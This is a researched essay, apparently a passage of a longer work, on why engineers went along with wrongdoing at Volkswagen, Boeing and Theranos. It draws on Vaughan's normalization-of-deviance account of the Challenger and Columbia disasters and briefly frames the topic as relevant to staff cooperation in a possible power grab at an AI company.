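# Why engineers go along with corporate wrongdoing: Volkswagen, Boeing, Theranos and the prospect of a power grab at an AI company

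## Three companies whose engineers went along with wrongdoing

Organizational wrongdoing occurs when members of a company or public body break the law, deceive outsiders or endanger the public in the course of their ordinary work. Sociologists, psychologists and management researchers have studied it for decades. Much of their work concerns people well below the top, because any sizable scheme needs their help. An executive who wants a car to pass an emissions test it should fail needs other people to write the software, sign the certification papers and answer the regulator's letters.

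At Volkswagen, Boeing and Theranos, some employees built, certified or operated things that deceived regulators or harmed the public, and most of their colleagues kept working. Their conduct is puzzling because they had long training and respectable careers in professions that condemn it. Engineering codes of ethics commonly place public safety above duty to an employer, and a medical laboratory exists to give doctors results they can rely on. The puzzle also matters to people who study AI governance and worry about a power grab, meaning an attempt by leaders of an AI company to use its systems to gain control over others that no law or legitimate process gives them. Such leaders would probably need their staff, at least at first, so the success of a power grab would depend a good deal on whether the staff helped.

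### The three cases

In 2006 engineers at Volkswagen, the German carmaker, began to design a diesel engine for the United States, which was about to tighten its limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), exhaust gases that harm the lungs. According to *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a January 2017 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, the people in charge of the project realised that they could not build an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. They decided to cheat the test. Regulators test cars on rollers, at speeds that follow a published pattern. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and ran the emission controls properly during the test, but cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Software or hardware that makes emission controls work better in an official test than on the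 road is called a defeat device, though the exact legal meaning differs by jurisdiction. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model year 2009 to 2016, as "clean diesel". After a university team published road measurements in 2014 that did not match the test results, employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations.

Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, and a grand jury indicted six managers and employees. Two of the six worked in quality management and product safety, the departments one would expect to catch defects. Trials continue in Germany. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (November 2026) describes the opening of the last large one, against six former managers and staff, with hearings planned until December 2028. The same court convicted four former managers of fraud in 2025, but an appeal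 is pending.

Boeing's case involves flight-control software and what the company told one office of its regulator. The 737 MAX carried the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input when a sensor indicated that the aircraft might stall. Boeing did not tell airlines and pilots about it, according to Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024). A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in a case brought by victims' families, attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS.

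The Aircraft Evaluation Group, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decided how much training pilots needed for the new 737 MAX. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), a deal that suspended a criminal charge on conditions, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. The deception concerned the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors estimated that it saved Boeing $243.6 million, based on the company's own estimate of what full-flight simulator training for the aircraft would have cost.

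The criminal case against Boeing never reached a jury. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's running summary of the case, prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 deal; Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea agreement that December. In 2025 the department had the charge dismissed in return for further payments and reforms. The Fifth Circuit let the dismissal stand in March 2026. Two weeks later the families asked the full court to reconsider, Chiem (2026) reported in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*.

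Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a Californian start-up, in 2003. She claimed that its technology could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip, and from 2013 the company sold tests to the public, partly through pharmacies. Its own device gave unreliable results, and in 2016 Theranos withdrew two years' worth of them, after patients and their doctors had already used them to make decisions. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. She is due to move from prison to a halfway house in 2027, according to Faheid (2026), in *ABC*. Another jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's second-in-command, of fraud, including fraud against patients. The US Supreme Court has since declined to hear his appeal, which leaves his sentence of nearly 13 years in place, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction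 Challenge*.

### Four positions, and three kinds of wrong

"Going along" covers people in very different situations, and an explanation that fits one may not fit another. Authors decide on a scheme or work out how to do it. Knowing implementers carry it out and understand what it does, like a programmer who codes the test-recognition function or a liaison officer who knowingly gives a regulator a false explanation. People with suspicions have noticed that something seems wrong, such as a measurement that makes no sense or a question that nobody will answer, and could learn more by asking. People who do not know about the wrongdoing do honest work on a different part of the product.

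The boundaries are blurry, and people cross them. Prosecutors allege that in July 2012 Volkswagen engineers explained the defeat device to two senior managers, who encouraged further concealment. Anyone who first learned of the software at such a meeting then had to decide what to do about it. In the latest Braunschweig trial, German prosecutors accuse the defendants of knowing about the device and failing in their duty to stop the cars' production and sale. It makes sense to count a manager who did this as a knowing implementer, even if they never touched the code, because production went on under their authority.

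The Boeing case shows how people close to a deception can be unaware of it. When prosecutors explained in 2021 why they had not imposed an outside monitor, they noted that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials, the ones responsible for airworthiness, about the wider range of conditions in which MCAS could operate. An engineer who knew of those conversations could reasonably have believed that the FAA knew. People who had suspicions are harder to find in the records of any of the three companies. Prosecutors rarely charge anyone for a suspicion, and people rarely write one down, so there may have been many more of them than the documents suggest.

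The kind of wrong a person took part in is a separate question from what they knew. In an honest mistake, people believe that the product is safe or the statement true, and they have taken reasonable care to check. In reckless risk-taking, they are aware of a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway, perhaps hoping that it will come to nothing. In fraud, someone knowingly says something false, or conceals something important, so that another person will rely on it. The size of the harm does not settle which of these it was, because an honest mistake can kill hundreds of people and a fraud may cost its victims only money.

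Volkswagen's defeat device is easy to judge, because the software had no purpose except to deceive. At Boeing, giving MCAS so much power based on a single sensor's reading could have been a mistake or a reckless choice, and people can disagree about that in good faith. But Boeing has admitted that misleading the Aircraft Evaluation Group was fraud. Theranos's device did not work, but the same is true of many honest inventors' devices. Selling patients its results while aware that they may be wrong is at least reckless, and telling investors that it works while knowing that it does not is fraud. A theory of how engineers come to misjudge a danger might therefore explain the design of MCAS but not Volkswagen's software.

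### Four questions for any explanation

Explanations of why people go along tend to sound plausible once the outcome is known. It helps to ask what each would lead one to expect of a particular person, and then to check. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Did the person know the standard, whether a law, a test limit or a rule of their profession?
2. Did they see that someone was breaking it?
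3. Did they hide it, or help others to?
4. Did they object, and if so, to whom and for how long?

If engineers went along because their group had slowly stopped noticing a violation, they should know the rule on paper but see no breach and have nothing to hide. If they went along out of fear, they should see the breach clearly, and there should be complaints that start and then stop. If they believed in the cause, they might see the breach and hide it with some enthusiasm.

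Concealment is probably the most informative of the four, since people don't usually hide what they regard as normal. It isn't conclusive, though, and it also matters whom they hid the practice from. Colleagues may come to treat a practice as routine among themselves while knowing that a regulator would not, in which case they would hide it only from outsiders.

A recorded objection is strong evidence that at least one person saw the problem. According to the charging documents, disagreements over the direction of Volkswagen's diesel project came out at a meeting, and the head of engine development then authorised the project to proceed. If that account is right, at least some of the engineers present knew there was something to argue about. We can infer much less when no objection from an engineer is on record, because the engineer may have seen nothing wrong, been afraid to speak, or complained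 where nobody took notes.

### Where the evidence comes from, and how it misleads

Most of what outsiders know about the three companies comes from legal proceedings: plea agreements and other settlements with prosecutors, indictments, trial testimony, and the emails and chat messages that investigators collected. A committee of the US House of Representatives also published a long report on Boeing. These sources are richer than the interviews and surveys that scholars of organizations often have to rely on, but hardly anyone produced them to explain behaviour.

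Everyone who contributes to such a record has something at stake. Employees under investigation have good reason to say that they did not know or were following orders. These claims can make a knowing implementer look like someone who did not know, or an author of the wrongdoing look like an implementer. Witnesses who cooperate with prosecutors have a reason to blame their superiors. Companies have the opposite interest, because blaming a couple of rogue employees does them much less damage than blaming management. Testimony is more trustworthy when it hurts the person who gives it, or when people with opposed interests agree.

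Settlements are less reliable than they look, because lawyers for both sides negotiate the facts, and a company's agreement to them doesn't mean a court has found them true. In the 2021 agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice described the misconduct at Boeing as confined to a small number of employees, with no help from senior management. The considerations listed in the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) omit this description and add that Boeing's controls against fraud were inadequate at the time. In their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the Ethiopian crash, and other victims' relatives called the 55 facts that prosecutors and Boeing had agreed on "limited" and added their own. The relatives wanted the court to weigh these additional facts before accepting a plea deal, so their account isn't neutral either.

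Boeing has admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA, and under the 2025 agreement it may not publicly contradict this. Prosecutors tried only one person over the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, who had been the aircraft's chief technical pilot. His lawyers denied that he had misled regulators, as Deccan Herald's *Boeing reaches $2.5 billion settlement with US over 737 Max* notes, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. The acquittal doesn't strictly contradict Boeing's admission, because it means that the jury was not sure of his guilt, but the admission doesn't prove what he knew and intended. Boeing also accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court, as Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. That settles who pays but leaves open which employees understood what.

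Messages that employees wrote at the time, when they didn't expect outsiders to read them, are usually the best evidence of what they saw. But people joke and exaggerate in chat, and a minor grumble can read like a warning after a crash. Some of the messages are also gone. Volkswagen's guilty plea included obstruction of justice for destroying documents about the scheme, and the people who destroyed them presumably chose incriminating ones.

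The other large bias comes from the choice of cases. Volkswagen, Boeing and Theranos are famous because they ended in disaster. Even if all three set their engineers very hard targets, we couldn't conclude that the targets were the cause, because many other companies set hard targets too, and nobody investigates the ones where nothing went wrong. There is also no court record of the project that ended because an engineer refused to write the code and a manager backed down. We can therefore use the three cases to show that a particular process took place, and sometimes to rule one out, but not to work out how often engineers comply when a company asks them to do something wrong. The cases almost certainly make compliance look more common than it is. Estimating how common it is, or isolating a cause, requires comparisons with people who faced similar pressure and behaved differently, or experiments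 that vary the pressure. Experiments are limited too, because volunteers in a laboratory aren't risking their careers.

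## Normalization of deviance: Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch

The best-known explanation of how competent engineers come to accept something dangerous grew out of a disaster at NASA. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold in hot gas at a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that O-rings were coming back damaged. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against flying in the cold.

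The sociologist Diane Vaughan worked on the case for about nine years, and her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* made the term "normalization of deviance" famous. The term describes how a group comes to accept as normal signals or practices that its own earlier standard would have rejected. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) defined it more exactly for the shuttle. Engineers and managers "normalized" a piece of evidence when they first took it as a sign of potential danger and then, after considering it, reinterpreted it as acceptable in an official decision. Deviance here means that the hardware was not performing as its designers had predicted. Engineers and managers accepted this openly, in formal risk assessments.

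### How damaged O-rings became acceptable

Each joint had a primary O-ring and a secondary one behind it. Under the original standard, any joint that sealed poorly violated the design specifications, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the later loss of the shuttle Columbia. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring. The engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and recommended that NASA keep flying. Vaughan regards this as the critical decision because it set the precedent for later ones.

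From then on the same five steps kept recurring:

1. Engineers found a signal of potential danger, such as an eroded O-ring in a returned booster.
2. They officially acknowledged it as a potential danger.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

The third step caused the trouble, because each review compared the new damage with the damage the group had last accepted, not with the original design. Suppose, for illustration, that a group will accept damage up to 10% worse than the last it accepted. No single decision looks reckless, but after eight of them the group could be accepting more than twice the damage it started with. The joint's official classification drifted too. NASA had raised it to "Criticality 1", a label based on what would happen if the joint failed, but later lowered it to "1-R". The R stood for redundant, because the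 second ring was supposed to back up the first. In the month before the launch, NASA closed out the problem in its reporting system.

Engineers also learn by revising standards in light of experience, and some early predictions about a new machine will be too strict. Members of a group may struggle to tell whether they are learning or gradually accepting more risk. But NASA's engineers established only how the O-rings were eroding, never why, and launches continued while a fix that would have removed the problem remained unfinished.

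### The work group, the schedule and the hierarchy

*System Effects*, a chapter Vaughan wrote after the Columbia accident, traces the process to three connected causes. One is that the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the boosters came to share the belief that the joints were an acceptable risk, so it was safe to fly. They could keep believing this because signs of danger were seldom clear and were often mixed with good news. They would find damage, trace it to something like a piece of lint on an O-ring, fix it, and then see several flights return without damage.

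At other times the signal seemed weak. In January 1985 a shuttle sat on the launch pad through three nights of about 20°F (−7°C), and engineers later found that hot gas had eroded the primary ring and reached the secondary, the worst damage so far. But they had no proof that cold was responsible, and they thought such a cold spell was unlikely to recur in Florida, so nobody hurried to collect data on temperature. By mid-1985 erosion was appearing on every flight. The group knew that its new procedure for positioning the rings made erosion more likely, so eroded rings now seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

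Vaughan's second cause, the culture of production, helps to explain why they did not stop to find out more. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself by flying often, and its leaders declared it operational after four flights, when engineers were still learning how it behaved. Nobody had to be told that the schedule mattered. NASA also kept the Apollo programme's insistence on quantitative evidence, which here worked against caution, because an engineer's hunch could not justify halting launches to run tests as long as the numbers supported flying. People who had completed every required procedure felt that they had done all they could for safety.

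The third cause is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labour, hierarchy and paperwork keep people from seeing the whole, without anyone hiding it. People throughout NASA knew that O-rings were eroding, but senior officials had no independent way to judge how serious the erosion was. Before each launch the agency held a four-tier Flight Readiness Review, in which specialists were supposed to attack one another's analyses, but the upper tiers relied on the booster group's analysis. Presentations also got shorter at each tier, and doubts dropped out. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests.

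### Managers who followed the rules

Vaughan chose Challenger as a typical case of organizational misconduct, in which people break rules to reach a goal, according to *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), an interview published just after the book. She then read about 5,000 pages of testimony and came to think that she had made "a tremendous mistake". What looked like violations turned out to be consistent with NASA's own rules. For example, NASA had waived its requirements for the O-rings, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts, but a waiver was an official act and left a record. Vaughan found that the managers had obeyed every launch-decision rule from 1977 through the night before the disaster. She concluded that the launch was a mistake produced by conformity, and that the managers had not calculated that the schedule was worth seven lives.

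The official inquiry had taken a harsher view. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed a flawed decision process and failures in communication. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, summarizes the commission as finding that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan could accept "should have known", since people can be badly wrong while following every rule, so the dispute is over whether they knew. She points out that managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could have waited for that afternoon's launch window, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F (4 to 10°C). This makes it harder to believe that the managers saw the danger and launched anyway, though it isn't decisive, because the afternoon would still have been colder than the limit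 the engineers wanted.

### The engineers' protest

Some engineers protested before the launch, which is odd if the group had stopped seeing the danger. Six months earlier, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" (Michigan Public, 2026). On the eve of the launch, in a teleconference of 34 people at three sites, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. Accounts differ on how united they were. Vaughan writes that some engineers favoured launching and that the commission called only the opponents to testify. Thiokol's Brian Russell, in a 40th-anniversary account in the Daily Herald, remembers that every engineer in the Utah room was opposed.

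Vaughan replies that these same engineers kept recommending flight in formal reviews throughout 1985, even as their worries grew. When they finally said no, their earlier analyses counted against them. Their hastily prepared charts were also inconsistent. The engineers asked for a minimum temperature of 53°F but included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and had given trouble at 75°F. They had used some of the same charts before to argue for launching. By Vaughan's account, all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade anyone.

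This is a good answer, but it narrows the concept. A group can normalize a danger in its official decisions while individual members remain afraid of it. A signed risk assessment is therefore evidence of what the group was prepared to certify, but not necessarily of what each person who worked on it believed.

The other difficulty with Vaughan's account is the role of power in the decision. Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's recommendation against launching, and one of them asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. *You Can't Fool Mother Nature* (Geddry, 2026) retells Boisjoly's testimony that a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed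 its position to accommodate a major customer.

Vaughan agrees that the managers intimidated the engineers and that everyone felt pressure from the schedule. She disputes that anyone knowingly compromised safety to launch on time. In her account, Marshall's managers were, as usual, challenging an analysis they would have to defend to their own superiors. Both sides misread the discussion because nobody could see the people at the other sites. While Thiokol was conferring, the most senior Marshall official involved was listing the people to call to stop the launch. When Thiokol came back with its approval, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had anything to add. The engineers who still objected said nothing, so people at the other sites did not know they disagreed.

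But the managers broke with routine that night by asking the engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, when engineers normally had to prove that it was safe. Vaughan wrote the chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that makes this point. The chapter also reports the objectors' testimony that management's authority had intimidated them. Normalization explains well why the managers began the call believing that the joint was safe, but the people who had changed their minds lost the argument partly because of hierarchy and, for some of them, probably fear.

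### Columbia, and the question of blame

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to come loose, just as they had not expected O-ring erosion, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that some may have come loose on every mission. NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing, and managers turned them down.

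Vaughan found the same three causes behind the loss of Columbia, along with some differences. Worried engineers had written a series of memos before the Challenger launch, but there were none about foam before Columbia, perhaps because NASA had budgeted for damaged heat-shield tiles before the first shuttle flew. In that sense, NASA had accepted the danger as normal even more thoroughly before Columbia.

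The recurrence is impressive, but it isn't an independent test of the theory. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006) that the board's chairman read her book about two weeks after the accident and championed its ideas, and that she later joined the board's staff. The investigators' comparison of the foam problem with other technical faults from the same period is more persuasive. NASA had halted launches for some of those faults under the same budget and schedule, so pressure alone can't explain why it flew with the foam problem. It also seems to have mattered that foam strikes were frequent, ambiguous and apparently harmless, whereas the faults that stopped launches could plainly destroy a shuttle.

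Columbia also gave Vaughan her best answer to the charge that she lets individuals off. The managers responsible for the flawed Challenger decisions were transferred or retired early, yet 17 years later different people made a very similar error. One member of the board's team described Linda Ham, the manager who refused the images, as "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time". The board still insisted in its report that individuals are responsible for their actions, which is compatible with its argument that replacing them would not solve the problem. However, the claim that another manager in Ham's job would also have refused is an inference from the pattern and cannot be tested.

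Forty years after Challenger, Vaughan still held to her account. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, Winter 2025–26), she recalled that the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", but the archives changed her mind. She also described a NASA lunch after the Columbia report, where a woman in tears told her she couldn't believe "we did this again".

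### When the concept applies

Vaughan's analysis of the shuttle implies much stricter conditions for normalization of deviance than people now apply when they use the phrase for almost any bad habit an organization tolerates. The group must once have had a standard that ruled the practice out, and must have recognized the departure when it first happened. Its members must then have examined the departure and accepted it for reasons that made sense to them at the time, and that acceptance must have become the baseline for accepting more. One large gamble doesn't qualify, however foolish. There is usually also a run of apparent successes, since a bad outcome early on would have interrupted the process.

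The most demanding condition is that the people involved believed their conduct was acceptable under the rules that bound them, as the booster group did when it took its damaged O-rings through several levels of review. If they hid the practice from whoever enforced the standard, they probably knew that the standard still applied and that they were breaking it. Overseers may be unaware of the practice in either case, but structural secrecy covers only the cases in which nobody deliberately kept it from them.

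Vaughan herself has not always been so strict. In *System Effects* she says a similar slide seems to have occurred in the spread of drugs through professional sport, the abuse of prisoners by US soldiers in Iraq, and at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. At least some people in those cases were concealing what they did, so normalization in the strict sense could explain only part of what happened. The same limit applies to Volkswagen, whose engineers hid their software from regulators. The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand use "normalization" more broadly, for the way corruption becomes routine, and their version does not require an honest mistake.

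## Whether normalization of deviance explains deliberate fraud at Volkswagen

Journalists applied Vaughan's ideas to Volkswagen within months of the scandal breaking in September 2015. Michael Horn, who ran the company's American business, had told Congress that a couple of rogue engineers were responsible. Volkswagen had put the software in hundreds of thousands of cars, which made his explanation hard to believe, but it was also hard to believe that a conspiracy had run for years without leaking. In a 2015 New Yorker article, Paul Kedrosky raised the possibility that nobody had ever decided to cheat.

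Kedrosky's version, quoted by the sociology website The Society Pages, begins with "a few lines of engine-tuning software". Engineers then adjusted the code to detect one thing, change another and optimise a third. Each change seemed a slight improvement on the last, so no single step felt like a conspiracy, and executives had nothing obvious to notice. In this account, Volkswagen ended up with a defeat device that nobody had set out to build. Kedrosky made this explanation conditional on what investigators would find.

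Jerry Useem drew the same comparison with Challenger in The Atlantic in 2016, but put more weight on sincere belief. In the passage excerpted by Longreads, Useem wrote that NASA's people did not merely act as if nothing was wrong but "believed it". Useem also cited Denny Gioia, who coordinated recalls at Ford in the early 1970s, when the Ford Pinto tended to explode if another car hit it from behind. Gioia's team twice decided against a recall, and Gioia later remembered "no strong ethical overtones to the case whatsoever".

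Neither writer had access to Volkswagen's internal documents, but those documents could confirm or refute the hypothesis. If it is right, the gap between test and road emissions would have widened with each version of the software, and early emails would describe the code as tuning. Nobody would have asked a superior whether to go ahead with cheating, because nobody would have seen that there was such a decision to make.

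### How the software told a test from a road

The hypothesis is appealing partly because a modern engine's computer constantly adjusts the emission controls, and much of this is legal. American law uses the term "auxiliary emission control device" for any design element that senses something, such as temperature, vehicle speed or engine speed, and uses it to switch, delay or weaken part of the emission controls. A manufacturer has to describe and justify every such device when it applies for permission to sell a car. A device counts as a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can expect to meet, unless an exception applies, such as the car needing it to avoid damage. Since so much depends on the justification, one can imagine an engineer gradually moving from good reasons to poor ones.

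Volkswagen's software could recognise a drive cycle, the published speed pattern of an American emissions test. When it did, the car ran in what engineers called "dyno mode", after the dynamometer, the set of rollers on which regulators tested cars. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", with much weaker emission controls.

Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, built a larger 3.0-litre engine whose software achieved the same result in a different way. These cars sprayed AdBlue, a solution of urea and water, into the exhaust to break down NOx, and the software made them use less of it on the road than in the test. Audi could therefore fit a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room in the boot, and owners could drive further between services.

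Small changes could bring engineers close to a defeat device of this kind, but at some point someone has to write code that checks whether the car is following the regulator's test pattern. That check does nothing for the driver, so it is hard to see how the person writing it could mistake it for another improvement to the engine.

### The decisions of 2006 and 2007

When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it accepted the Statement of Facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. According to that statement, Volkswagen engineers borrowed the idea of two-mode software from Audi. On 17 May 2006, one of them emailed colleagues in engine development about an Audi feature called the "acoustic function", which was nearly always active in the settings for the planned American engine. The engineer called it "pure" cycle-beating, meaning a way to detect and defeat an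 emissions test, and warned that it could "absolutely not be used" like this in the American project.

The email is the strongest evidence against Kedrosky's hypothesis. In it, an engineer identified the function as cheating more than two years before the first of the cars went on sale. It is less clear whether the engineer objected to cheating, because the words "like this" leave open whether a better-disguised version would have been acceptable. The email therefore shows that people in the department had reason to know what the function was, but not whether they thought it was wrong.

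Other employees did object. During 2006, the supervisor running the project authorised engineers to use the software, although some of them had expressed concerns about whether it was proper. In the autumn, lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. Employees briefed him on the software's purpose and design at a meeting in about November. He decided to go ahead and told those present not to get caught. The statement paraphrases his words, but even a paraphrase of that instruction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the people at the meeting thought the software was legitimate.

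A new head of engine development took over in 2007, and technical problems reopened the argument. At the contentious meeting of 5 October, he let the project proceed. According to the statement, he knew that the cars could pass American tests only with the defeat device. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues three photographs of himself with California's governor, taken at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

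Senior people at Volkswagen therefore considered and approved the software at least twice before the company sold any of these cars. The software also had two modes from the start, so the discrepancy between test and road did not develop gradually.

### From repairs to concealment

The next recorded dispute came after the cars had been on American roads for several years. In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some of them. Engineers suspected that the defeat device was sometimes leaving cars in dyno mode during ordinary driving, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could stand for long.

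That July, in separate meetings, they explained their theory to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand and to a supervisor in quality management and product safety. They brought a document that illustrated how the software worked. Both told them to destroy it.

The engineers then improved the device by reprogramming the cars to start in street mode and switch into dyno mode only when the software recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn the wheel during a dynamometer test. Some employees again expressed concern and asked more senior managers for a decision. The head of engine development approved the feature in about April 2013. Volkswagen put it in new cars and later added it to existing ones during maintenance, while employees told regulators and customers that the update would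 improve the cars.

In March 2014 some employees learned of West Virginia University's road measurements. Engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. On 28 April its members gave the quality supervisor a presentation that included the fines Volkswagen might face per vehicle if regulators discovered the device. Supervisors chose to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate. When an employee emailed about the risks in May, a supervisor asked him to keep the matter confidential. In October, employees gave the California Air Resources Board false explanations involving driving patterns and technical faults.

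By the summer of 2015 regulators were threatening to withhold approval for the next year's cars. On 18 August two senior supervisors approved a script for hiding the defeat device at a meeting in California the next day. An employee departed from the script and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted on 3 September that it had used a defeat device.

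As the company prepared that admission, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming soon and that they should check what they had. Several took this as a hint to delete files. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them. One supervisor obtained a hard drive containing managers' emails from a colleague's office and had his assistant throw it away.

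### Who admitted knowing, and whom the courts have convicted

James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel development department since 1983, gave the clearest account by someone who worked on the software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat*, Liang admitted in 2016 that he and others had designed the software to cheat the American tests, and that he had helped make it work. He moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars, and later sat in meetings where colleagues misled regulators about them. Liang had agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, which gave him a reason to implicate his superiors. But he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own knowledge, and his plea makes it unlikely that the device emerged by accident.

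Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, pleaded guilty in 2017. His case mainly concerned the end of the scheme, when he helped mislead regulators who were asking why the cars polluted so much on the road. A judge sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and Schmidt to seven years.

The German courts have taken much longer. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. It sentenced Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, to four and a half years in prison over the sale of more than 2 million vehicles, according to Claims Journal (2025). Hadler's job and dates match those of the unnamed supervisor who led the October 2007 meeting. Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive electronics, received two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the most senior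 of the four, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months, and a former department head received a slightly longer one.

The court called it a particularly serious case of fraud, the dpa-AFX news agency reported in *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for prison terms of two to four years, so Hadler's sentence was longer than any they had sought. The defence had asked for three acquittals and a warning, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reported. One defence lawyer called the judgment wrong and announced an appeal the same day, according to *Urteil gegen Ex-VW-Manager* (2025).

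The defendants disagreed about who was to blame. According to heise online's *Emissions fraud*, the engineers claimed that people above them had imposed the manipulation over their objections, while management said it had only asked for the "problems" to be solved and had never insisted on illegal methods. Each side had an obvious interest in its story, but both stories include a deliberate choice to cheat and differ over who made it. This agreement is stronger evidence than either account on its own, because people with opposed interests have little reason to agree on something false that hurts them both.

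It is still unclear how far up the company people knew about the illegal software. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, has denied any responsibility. Prosecutors alleged that he knew of it by May 2014, Connor reported. The court has provisionally halted his case because he is unfit to stand trial, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*. By November 2026 prosecutors had 34 proceedings open over allegedly false testimony, one of them against a defendant in the fourth fraud trial, which is a reason to be cautious about witnesses' accounts of who knew what.

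Four fraud trials are now running in parallel in Braunschweig. Prosecutors say the last of them concerns more than nine million vehicles (Knauth 2026, *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*). The 2025 convictions are not final, and the remaining defendants are presumed innocent.

### The argument from concealment

The case against applying Vaughan's concept to Volkswagen is short:

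1. Normalization of deviance requires that the people involved believe their conduct is acceptable under the rules that bind them.
2. The Volkswagen employees who built and maintained the defeat device hid it from the regulators who enforced those rules.
3. People who hide a practice from a rule's enforcers know that it breaks the rule.
4. So normalization of deviance does not explain what these employees did.

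Rejecting the first premise by using the term more loosely, as Vaughan herself has done when writing about Enron, gives up most of the explanation. If "normalized" means only that cheating became routine, it describes what happened at Volkswagen but not why trained engineers put up with it. Useem's version also depends on sincere belief, so dropping the premise wouldn't rescue it.

The second premise rests largely on a statement that lawyers negotiated. It may understate how far up the company the knowledge went, because the "supervisors" in it are all employees below board level, which suited Volkswagen's board. I see no comparable reason to doubt that the engineers and their supervisors hid the device. The 2006 email was written at the time, and Liang's admissions were against his own interest. Volkswagen also had little to gain by inventing objections from its own engineers, since those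 objections make the decision to go ahead look worse.

The earlier evidence of concealment is the strongest, however, particularly the instruction in 2006 not to get caught, because it shows an intention to hide the software before there was anything to cover up. The deletions of 2015 show that employees feared the law once regulators were closing in, but they might have seen the problem only then, and some of the 40 may have learned of the device quite late. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the concealment of 2014.

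Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, since a group can hide from outsiders what it accepts internally. Volkswagen's engineers might have thought the American limits unreasonable, or seen the test as a formality that any clever engineer would try to beat. They would then have kept quiet around regulators without feeling they were doing anything especially wrong.

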